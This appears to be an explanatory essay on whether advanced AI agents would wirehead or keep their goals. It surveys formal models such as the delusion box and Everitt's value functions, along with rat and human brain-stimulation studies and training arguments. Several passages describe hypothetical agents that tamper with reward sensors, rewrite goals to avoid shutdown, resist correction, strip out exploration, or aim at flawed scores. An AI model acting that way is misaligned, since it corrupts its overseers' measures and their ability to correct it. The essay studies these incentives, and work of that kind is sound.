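People have preferences about their own goals more often than this strange example suggests. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children yet. They may already value becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or they may want the experience and social role of being a parent, and accept the change of goals that comes with it. Either way, their present values give them a reason to change, so parenthood needn't conflict with the current-goals test. It is harder to say whether people can rationally change their final goals when their present values give them no reason to, and the answer bears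 on whether intelligence and goals are separable.

An agent whose goals are visible to others may also change them for social signalling, to make a better impression. Bostrom suggests that it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, so that others can trust it to fulfil its side of a bargain. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more hostile version, in which an agent comes to value revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off, and reveals this to deter attackers. Neither new goal makes the agent more contented.

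But signalling can lead to a limited sort of contentment. Suppose the paperclip machine's owners are alarmed that it wants to make as many clips as possible. If it keeps that goal, it has a 5% chance of avoiding shutdown and making a billion clips, so it expects 50 million. If it verifiably rewrites its goal so that 100 million clips will fully satisfy it, it has a 90% chance of making them, so it expects 90 million. The rewrite is therefore better by its current goal. If the machine later becomes strong enough to defy its owners, it will still have no reason to restore the old goal, because it will judge that choice by the new one. The machine becomes content only after making 100 million clips, though, and its owners have little reason to demand one that is content without making any.

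The other two situations give the Lebowski theorem less support. In one, the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals. If a machine wants above all to please its owner, and the owner wants it to have peace of mind, it might well make itself content, but it would do so for the owner. In the other, limited storage can justify discarding part of a utility function that the agent is very unlikely to need. A chess machine might delete its detailed preferences about checkers if it never expects to play checkers. Omohundro thinks even this is risky, because circumstances change, and unlikely to be worthwhile, because utility functions usually take up little of a system's resources. The agent would be deleting part of its goal to free up room for pursuing the rest, which gives it no reason to delete the whole goal.

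### An agent that can't be sure its goals would survive

Omohundro expected AI systems both to improve themselves and to protect their goals. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that these tendencies conflict. He points out that the familiar reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to build or become one.

Suppose a paperclip-making system, AI1, wants to create a more capable AI2. It could give AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. But if the formula rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI2 would be a stronger competitor for the same metal. AI1 might instead have AI2 share the very same function, or retrain itself and become AI2. Salib argues that this still isn't safe, because a system may learn to value something other than what the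 objective function rewards. AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. AI2, trained on the same function, might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but it would be a disaster by AI1's values because AI1 never valued paperclips as such.

Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a virtual environment. It received a reward only for opening chests, and during training there were always more chests than keys. The experimenters then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. The AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were now useless. It seems to have learned to value keys at least as much as chests. The result also counts somewhat against Premise 2, since keys are part of the system's environment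 and not its reward. However, the system was simple and had no opportunity to edit its reward.

AI1 can't avoid the problem by copying its learned goals directly, because in current systems they are spread across billions of parameters that no one knows how to interpret. Making exact copies of itself is safer, but if AI1 values the metal that *it* bends, each copy will value the metal it bends itself and become a rival. Faster hardware is safer still, though Salib thinks a large increase in speed alone might change what a system prioritises.

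He argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and making sure that an improved system keeps its goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, since recognising a problem is easier than solving it. He therefore predicts that progress would plateau for a time once AI systems reach roughly human-level ability, at least if the choice is left to them. Ren and colleagues have since described self-improving agents in deployed systems, but this refutes the prediction only if those agents understand the risk and are free to refuse.

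An expected-utility maximiser should sometimes risk its goals, however. Suppose an upgrade would multiply AI1's expected output by $k$ if its goals survive, which has probability $p$, and reduce it to zero otherwise. Upgrading beats never upgrading whenever $pk>1$. If $k=10$, AI1 should accept any chance of survival above 10%, and for a superintelligence $k$ might be enormous. Salib's argument is a better reason to delay an upgrade than to refuse one forever. If $p$ is 30% today and AI1 could raise it to 99% by studying the problem first, an immediate upgrade multiplies its expected output by 3 and a later one by 9.9. AI1 should then wait if its chance of lasting that long is above about 30%.

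An agent that declines to improve itself is not necessarily content. Salib's AI1 keeps bending metal while it waits. It might gamble on an upgrade that has a good chance of preserving its goal, but by the same calculation it has no reason to make itself content, because a contented AI1 would bend no metal even if the change went as planned.

### Whether the reply is circular

This argument can seem circular. Omohundro says in the talk that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", which is hard to dispute but doesn't seem to tell us much. If we define an agent as something that maximises a fixed utility function, then by definition it won't choose a future that scores badly by that function.

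The charge is unfair to the basic inference, because the conclusion isn't built into the definition of a maximiser. The chess machine's goal concerns games of chess and doesn't mention the machine's future goals. To conclude that the machine would want to keep that goal, we have to add that its later behaviour depends on its later goals and that it can foresee this. There are also exceptions, such as the system whose goal is for its utility function to be zero. It is a maximiser too, and it erases its goal at the first opportunity.

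But the charge is fair against anyone who uses the chess machine to show that no superintelligence would wirehead, because the example assumes a goal about the world, which a defender of Premise 2 denies. The example does work against Bach's claim, which is about *every* superintelligent AI. One possible superintelligence that sees how to raise its counter and has no reason to do so would refute that claim, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.

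## What the formal models show

Several researchers have modelled both sides of this dispute mathematically. Every agent in their models always chooses the best option by its own calculation. Some of these agents make themselves content and others refuse, so perfect optimisation alone doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on what the agent is optimising.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and plans for the best expected result. No real computer could run it. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation, and the observation passes through the delusion box on its way in. The agent's action includes a program $d$ for the box, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends:

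$$o=d(o_{\text{env}})$$

At first, $d$ changes nothing. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be fairly confident the box exists. They then compare four agents that plan the same way and differ only in their goals and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and wants as much of it as possible over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to report 1 every time. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step if it ignores a box that does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if we generously assume that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

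$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work pays 0.8, the agent gives it up by the time it is about 83% sure of the box.

The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose three observations in a row are enough to show success, and achieving the goal without the box takes ten steps. The box then provides the utility seven steps sooner, which makes it $2^7=128$ times as large. This agent should try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. Premise 3, that altering the measure is easier than achieving the goal, matters here because the agent is extremely impatient.

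The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show something monotonous.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that it thought improbable, because those rule out the most hypotheses about its environment. It learns little from a box that runs a program the agent wrote, so it mostly observes the real world. Ring and Orseau claim only that it won't use the box *consistently*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the box can't produce truly random observations, because the agent might be satisfied with watching those.

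Ring and Orseau deliberately call their arguments for these results "statements" rather than theorems, though the argument about the reward-seeking agent is hard to fault. They note that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box.

Of the three agents that use the box, the reward-seeker has to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else, while the other two must replace their observations and so blind themselves. None of them risks anything by doing this, because nothing in this first model can harm them. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker can come to behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

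"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. But people mostly want machines to do something other than satisfy their own curiosity, and none of the paper's four agents has a goal about the world itself. All four get their utility from what they observe. The knowledge-seeker resists the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own observations, only because fake observations don't provide the knowledge it seeks.

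### Three ways to value the future

An agent in the delusion box model keeps the same utility function throughout. To study agents that rewrite their goals, Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose at every step both what to do in the world and which utility function to have next. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less.

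An agent that considers such a change has to predict how it will behave afterwards, and it has to score the result by some utility function. Let $u_t$ be its present utility function, $u_{k+1}$ the one it will have after step $k$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened up to step $k$. Write $E_{\text{same}}$ for an expectation that assumes the agent will go on choosing actions as it does now, and $E_{\text{true}}$ for one that takes into account how the modified agent will really choose. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, which in this notation are:

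$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}}=E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}=E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}}=E_{\text{true}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Despite the name, it need not feel pleasure. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but overlooks that changing itself will change its behaviour. A realistic agent foresees that change and scores the result by its present utility function, which is the current-goals test.

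Suppose the paperclip machine makes 0.8 of the possible paperclips at every step if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites the goal, it makes none, but its new utility function always returns 1.

| Value function | Behaviour it predicts after a rewrite | Utility function it scores by | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Still makes paperclips | The new one | 0.8 | 1 | Rewrites |
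| Ignorant | Still makes paperclips | The present one | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Makes none | The present one | 0.8 | 0 | Refuses |

These values are per step, and discounting doesn't affect their ranking. With $\gamma=0.9$, a constant stream is worth ten times its value per step, so the hedonistic machine compares 10 with 8.

The hedonistic machine would accept the rewrite even if it knew that it would stop making paperclips. It wrongly predicts that it will go on making them, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their result also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its behaviour correctly, since the new utility function returns 1 whether or not there are any paperclips. Better foresight could make an ignorant agent realistic, but it can't do the same for a hedonistic agent, whose mistake, if it is one, isn't about the facts.

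### What the theorems assume

The theorem about hedonistic agents shows that always installing the utility function that returns 1 everywhere is an optimal policy. No policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this one reaches that value from any starting point. The theorem assumes that utility has a maximum and that the agent can install the constant function. It holds regardless of the agent's other actions, so it does not support Premise 5, that a contented agent has no reason to act.

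Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a single self-modification, assuming that its beliefs, utilities and available policies don't depend on the record of its past modifications. Such an agent could therefore modify itself in nearly any way, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to choose contentment over damaging its own circuits or adopting an unrelated goal, such as acquiring staples.

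The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports goal preservation. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, in every situation that actually comes up. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original goal, because that is what its value function measures. This resembles the charge of circularity against Omohundro. Their theorem adds that a long chain of successors won't drift from that goal, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. An earlier proof by Hibbard required the agent to modify itself only for a strict improvement. Under that rule even an ignorant agent doesn't modify itself, so Hibbard's proof shows only that some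 optimal policy is safe, while Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy is.

Their theorem assumes what they call modification independence, which means that neither the agent's observations nor the utility of any outcome depends on which modifications the agent has made. They describe the part about observations as mainly technical, but together the two parts exclude some of the cases in which Bostrom and Omohundro allow that an agent might change its goals. If the paperclip machine softens its goal to reassure its owners, what happens next depends on the goal they see. Omohundro's system that wants its own utility function to be zero gets its utility from the modification itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these agents would keep their goals.

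Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist correction if its original goal was wrong. If its designers planned to update its utility function as it learns, the agent will want to become one that doesn't learn. It may also remove any random exploration that its designers built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

A more basic limitation is that a reward-maximiser that protects its original goal is protecting the goal of getting reward, so Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box applies to it in full. For example, the chess agent that found a bug in its text interface has the last reward it received as its utility function. Everitt and colleagues say that, with realistic values, it wouldn't replace this function with "return 1", because its future self would then be worse at winning. But they add in a footnote that their result doesn't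 rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to give full reward for lost games.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

The obvious remedy is to make the utility function depend on the world itself rather than on the agent's observations. Hibbard, who had earlier proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness, worked out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) how an agent could do this even though it receives only observations.

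He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was glad that they seemed reasonably happy. He was judging his mental model of the dogs, built from past observations, rather than what he could see at that moment. Watching a film on television didn't distort the model, because he treated what he saw as make-believe.

Hibbard's agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then works out what the hidden parts of the world have probably been doing according to that model, and takes the average utility over the possibilities $z$:

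$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

One of his two examples has a switch that is either on or off and is reset to a random position every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly bets on the switch's next position. It normally observes the switch through a sensor, but it can override the sensor's reading with any value it chooses. If it watches the switch, it can win three of every four bets and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the override on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. Showing itself a winning position gains it nothing, because its utility depends on the switch's actual position, as inferred by its model.

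In this example, self-delusion harms the agent by depriving it of fresh information it needs. Hibbard notes that this would not be true in a world without chance, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. The agent would then have no reason either to avoid the delusion box or to seek it.

His evidence is two small examples, and he doesn't claim to have proved that a broad class of agents never delude themselves. The approach also requires the designer to know something about the world beforehand. The designer has to describe what the agent should care about, such as the health of a particular person, John Smith, in terms that will match something in a model the agent hasn't yet learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

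An inaccurate model creates other dangers. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter turn the central idea into a short theorem. They split the state of the world into the agent's self-delusion $d$, meaning whatever it has done to its reward sensor, and everything else, $x$. A reward-maximiser values an action $a$ by the reward $r$ it expects its sensor to report:

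$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{x,d,r}P(x,d\mid a)\,P(r\mid x,d)\,r$$

It deludes itself if it can find an action that makes a high reading nearly certain. Now take an agent whose utility function depends only on $x$. Adding up over all the possible delusions leaves

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

and $d$ has dropped out. If there are 1,000 paperclips in the warehouse, this agent gives them the same utility when its camera shows a million. It has no incentive to wirehead *directly*, that is, to use self-delusion as a way of scoring well by a fixed utility function.

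The proof takes three lines and depends almost entirely on the assumption that $u$ ignores $d$. A utility function that takes the state of the world as its input can still violate this assumption, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter construct a function that takes the whole state and returns the reward sensor's reading. An agent with that function is technically maximising a feature of the world, but it will delude itself at the first opportunity.

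The distinction between caring about the world and caring about the measure is not entirely clean. The paperclip machine's counter is also a physical object, so a machine that wants the counter to read high has a goal about one small piece of matter. The condition that tampering leaves utility unchanged can still hold approximately. If tampering with the sensor never changes the utility of a state by more than some small amount, the agent can't gain more than that amount by tampering.

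### Tampering with the evidence about the goal

Few people would try to write down a utility function for "make humans happy", so some designs have the agent learn its utility function from evidence. This again gives the agent an incentive to induce its own contentment, in a less obvious form that Everitt and Hutter call indirect wireheading.

Their example is a chess agent that isn't sure what it is supposed to achieve. It gives a probability of 2/3 to ordinary chess, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a perverse version in which losing is worth 1. It can steer the game to a neutral position, worth 0 under either version, or it can lose. With these beliefs, losing is worth

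$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$$

and the agent should prefer the neutral position.

But suppose the agent can also rig its reward sensor to report 1 whatever happens. It could then lose on purpose and treat the reading as evidence of what its goal was. Ordinary chess scores a loss as −1, so a reading of 1 rules out ordinary chess. The agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose and has therefore done perfectly. Because it can foresee this, it values the plan at 1 and chooses it over the neutral position.

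Both candidate goals are about the chessboard, not the sensor. The agent becomes satisfied by changing what it believes its goal to be. This doesn't fit any of the four simple routes to contentment well, because the falsified input matters only for its effect on that belief.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the problem affects every agent that learns its goal from reward without a safeguard. After each reading $r$, such an agent keeps only the utility functions that give the current state a value of exactly $r$, so the value it expects always equals the reward it expects. This makes it mathematically equivalent to a plain reward-maximiser.

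Dewey's argument that an agent should distrust sensors it remembers tampering with also applies here, and it works if the agent can tell which states involve tampering. Everitt and Hutter agree that this would probably solve the problem, but they doubt designers could build it in when the agent's representation of the world is as hard to read as a neural network.

Everitt and Hutter propose a test that can be applied without anyone recognising tampering. The agent may take an action only if the readings it predicts match the readings its beliefs about the goal lead it to expect. For the rigged loss, the agent predicts a reading of 1 with certainty, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves a 1, so the action fails the test. The agent can still learn from readings that it doesn't control. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you should learn whether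 there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look.

They prove that, with this restriction, the agent values each action by its current beliefs about the goal and has no incentive to change those beliefs. They also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. The reward-maximiser always went to a state where the sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

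The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and the designers must supply beliefs about the goal that agree with the agent's predictions whenever the sensor is accurate. A more troubling gap is that one of the candidate goals might be "make the sensor report a high reward", which fits every possible reading, so no evidence can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this candidate may be harmless if the agent gives it a low enough probability at the start. But proponents of the Lebowski theorem could fairly say that this is their point about training, since evidence that consists only of reward can never rule out the hypothesis that reward is the goal.

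### What the models leave out

The delusion box alters a signal on its way to the agent. A real agent might instead put pressure on whoever hands out the reward, but the models above mostly treat the source of the reward as beyond the agent's reach. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes preventing such pressure with agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value.

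The theorem that realistic agents will keep their goals also assumes that they know exactly which of their actions will modify them, and how. Everitt and colleagues consider relaxing this assumption an important next step. A system that has to learn from experience which actions modify it could easily change itself before it understands what it has done. It would be an ignorant agent when it modified itself, and afterwards it might no longer have the goal that would give it a reason to undo the change.

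Small imperfections in an agent's rationality may be enough to make self-modification harmful. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the safety result fails for agents of limited rationality. They consider agents that sometimes choose a worse action, start out slightly misaligned with human values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goal.

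As an invented example of exponential deterioration, suppose that each modification preserves 99% of an agent's performance. The agent would have about 37% of its original performance after 100 modifications and less than 1% after 500. Exponential deterioration lends some support to Yampolskiy's worry about accumulating errors and weakens the claim that a capable agent will reliably keep its goals, though such errors would not necessarily lead to contentment.

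The models also don't describe the systems that people build. Everitt and Hutter warn against reading too much into results about ideal reasoners, because a neural network doesn't update its beliefs perfectly (*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, 2018, a report they have since replaced with a newer paper). But they expect more intelligent agents to come closer to the ideal, which would make the models a better guide to a superintelligence than to present systems. They also point out that many practical agents learn only to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Such an agent has no explicit model of the world to which designers could attach a utility function like Hibbard's.

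The largest omission in these models is where goals come from. In each model, somebody writes down a utility function, or a list of candidates, and a rule for valuing the future. Training adjusts a system's behaviour without specifying either, and the resulting system might follow the hedonistic rule in some situations and the realistic one in others, or no rule that simple. Finding out requires experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested adding a delusion box to the environments in which researchers already train reinforcement learners. An environment where delusion is possible without a box would be even better, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to bend the light around its own camera.

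## What animals, people and trained AI systems do

Premise 2, that an agent ultimately values its own measure of success, is partly a claim about where goals come from. Animals and people get their goals from evolution and learning, and AI systems get whatever goals they have from training. We can therefore look at what these agents do when they gain access to their own measure of success.

If a rat presses a lever all day after feeling its effects, those effects may already have changed what it wants. The current-goals test concerns an agent that knows what the lever does but has never pressed it, a case that is much harder to observe.

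### Rats with electrodes

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident while exploring an area of the rat brain that controls sleep. One of his electrodes missed its target. He gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it entered a certain corner of its box, and it kept going back. In a 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he says he first took this for curiosity.

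Olds and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves. For *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner 1954), they implanted electrodes in 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on the current. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students, describes the procedure. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. Some of the results were:

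| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The last two rats seem to have avoided the current, since they pressed the lever only when it delivered none. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the paper's judgement that the septal current controlled the animals possibly more than any reward used in earlier experiments.

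The samples were tiny, but later work confirmed the pattern. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports an experiment with 76 electrodes in which rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11. At the most effective sites, they pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour.

Some rats also chose the current over food. Olds starved one rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at both ends. It stopped halfway along one arm, where it received the current, and never reached the food. In another experiment, which Olds describes in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. When he offered them the current during that time, they gave up food almost completely and would have starved if the experimenter hadn't intervened.

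Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that each shock merely created an urge that the next one relieved. A maze experiment contradicted this. The rats received the current only at the end of the maze, and their first run each day came long after the last shock. That run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The rats remembered the current and went looking for it. This is probably the best support for Premise 2 from the animal experiments.

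But none of these rats chose the current before experiencing it. The pedal in the lever box stood in front of the only opening, so a rat looking out would step on it about 25 times in the first hour even with no current. A rat with an electrode in one of the best sites began searching eagerly after the first shock. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes another experiment in which two seconds of stimulation in the part of an enclosure that a rat liked least changed where it spent its time for up to seven days. Brief direct reward can therefore change an animal's preferences quickly. We can't tell from these experiments whether a rat that understood what the electrode did would have wanted one before trying it.

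It is also doubtful that the rats were content. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Only the second rat seems to have had enough. According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, Olds originally thought that rats pressed because the current felt good, but later studies suggest that stimulating the hypothalamus can produce "wanting" without "liking". Researchers measure liking separately by putting sugar solution in a rat's mouth and watching how its face and tongue move.

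### People with electrodes

People can describe what electrical brain stimulation feels like, but their reports leave it unclear whether they seek it for pleasure. Around 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man, patient B-19, and used them in a notorious attempt to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 once stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours and protested whenever someone took the device away. Heath wrote that the patient felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. Gizmodo reports that the psychologist Kent Berridge read the records decades later and doubted that the stimulation was pleasurable, since a button that delivered pleasure shouldn't need pressing so often. Heath's own 1963 study of two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in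 Man*, had concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

A later case is more informative about choice. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years the paper covers, she had anxiety attacks and periods of almost complete inactivity along with her compulsive use.

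That inactivity is about as close as the human evidence comes to the collapse that the Lebowski theorem predicts. But she also sometimes begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. When she asked for help, she was judging her future by something other than stimulation. Her values may have alternated, or they may have stayed the same while the compulsion overpowered them. Either way, she hadn't calmly concluded that stimulation was all she wanted.

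She hadn't agreed to the surgery for pleasure either. Hardly anyone does, but that isn't strong evidence that people care more about other things. Olds pointed out that electrodes left in the brain for a long time create scar tissue that can cause epilepsy, so even someone who cared only about pleasure might sensibly refuse.

### Choosing the experience machine in advance

Philosophers have considered a case without the medical risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, without your knowing they were simulated, and asked whether you would plug in for life. This is the delusion-box route to contentment, and the person has to choose before trying it. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, says that most people decline. If they cared only about how their lives felt, they should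 accept.

People who refuse to plug into an experience machine may just dislike change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people whether they would leave a simulated life they were already living. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. In 2010, De Brigard gave three versions to 72 American undergraduates, 24 per version. When students were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to unplug. That fell to 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to unplug.

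If people valued contact with reality most, far more than 54% of the first group should have unplugged. But they don't seem to value only pleasant experience either, since nearly everyone would then have chosen Monaco, assuming they expected to enjoy it. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. His *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible cause and notes that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

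Weijers tried to measure how much these other factors contribute. Removing details of Nozick's story that might put people off raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added 12 points, and making neither option the status quo added another 12. The total change is 40 points, which is large. Weijers concludes that status quo bias best explains why people refuse, but the step aimed directly at it accounts for less than a third of the change. (Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, since you aren't attached to the stranger's life.)

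The preference for the status quo may not be irrational. *Experience machine experiments* describes an objection by Basil Smith, who argues that people may want to keep their existing relationships. Someone who learns that their friends are simulated may still care about them, and by that person's present values, staying in the machine is the better choice. For someone outside the machine, the same attachment to existing friends would be a reason not to enter. So the reversed surveys weaken the claim that people value reality as such, but they don't show that people value the measure instead. The results are compatible with the current-goals test, which doesn't specify which goals an agent has.

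The surveys are also rather weak evidence about AI. The 54% figure comes from a group of 24 students, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The students were imagining a choice no one has ever faced, and an AI system might not share people's attachments or their dislike of change.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward is by default something that shapes an AI system, and that we shouldn't assume the system wants it. A simple learning rule called REINFORCE shows why. After the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the rule changes the system's parameters $\theta$ by

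$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the system gives to that action, $b$ is a running average of past rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In similar situations, the action becomes more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

The reward controls how much the parameters change, even if the system has no concept of reward. Such training strengthens counter-editing only if the paperclip machine edits its counter during training, but if it does so even by chance, the training strengthens that behavior very effectively.

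This is right about the mechanism, but it leaves open what a capable system will end up wanting. The opposing view is that a capable learner will work out how its trainers score it and come to aim at the score, because doing so earns higher scores. Suppose trainers use 100 tasks and the scoring is flawed on five. A system that always does what the trainers intended scores 0.9 on every task. A system that works out what will score well gets 0.9 on 95 tasks and a perfect 1 on the five flawed ones, for an average of 0.905. The advantage is small, but it always favors aiming at the score, and training can go on for a very long time.

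Five separate bad habits would produce the same average as a general goal of getting high scores. Training doesn't distinguish between a system with that goal and one with the five habits if they behave identically. Even a system with the goal may value high scores only when they come from doing tasks, so it might have no reason to edit the register where the scores are stored.

### Why an agent might avoid what it would come to want

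Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who uses the brain as a model for future AI, describes how an agent could learn entirely from reward and still refuse to wirehead. His agent learns a value function, which estimates how good a thing or plan is based on past experience. When reward arrives, the agent raises its estimate of whatever came just before. Over time it comes to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to precede reward.

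Byrnes imagines an agent that receives reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. The agent can see the button and will probably come to want people to press it. It may even seize control of the button. A wire behind the wall connects the button to the agent's reward circuit, and shorting it would produce at least as much reward. The agent may fully understand this and still leave the wire alone, because its value function has never linked the wire to reward. From its current point of view, breaking into the wall would destroy the thing it likes best and make it stop caring about the button.

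A simplified version of the learning rule for a single plan is

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent values pressing the button at 0.8 and shorting the wire at −0.2, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. It chooses the button. Now suppose that it shorts the wire once by accident and receives a reward of 10. Its estimate for the wire jumps to

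$$-0.2+0.5\,(10+0.2)=4.9$$

and from then on it chooses the wire.

So wireheading can be unattractive to an agent until it tries it once, and very attractive afterward. Byrnes compares this to addictive drugs and doubts that anyone gets addicted just by understanding how a drug works. The rats and the pain patient fit his claim about what happens after the first try, since none of them had sought out the first dose. His claim that wireheading is unattractive beforehand is harder to check, because people who avoid cocaine have usually heard what it does to its users. An agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present values, as the realistic value function does, even has a reason to avoid wireheading.

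One critic thinks this balance is too delicate. A dim agent would be happy watching videos of someone pressing the button, a brighter one would want the real button, and an even brighter one would notice the wire and want that. The critic asks why greater intelligence should stop at exactly the level Byrnes needs.

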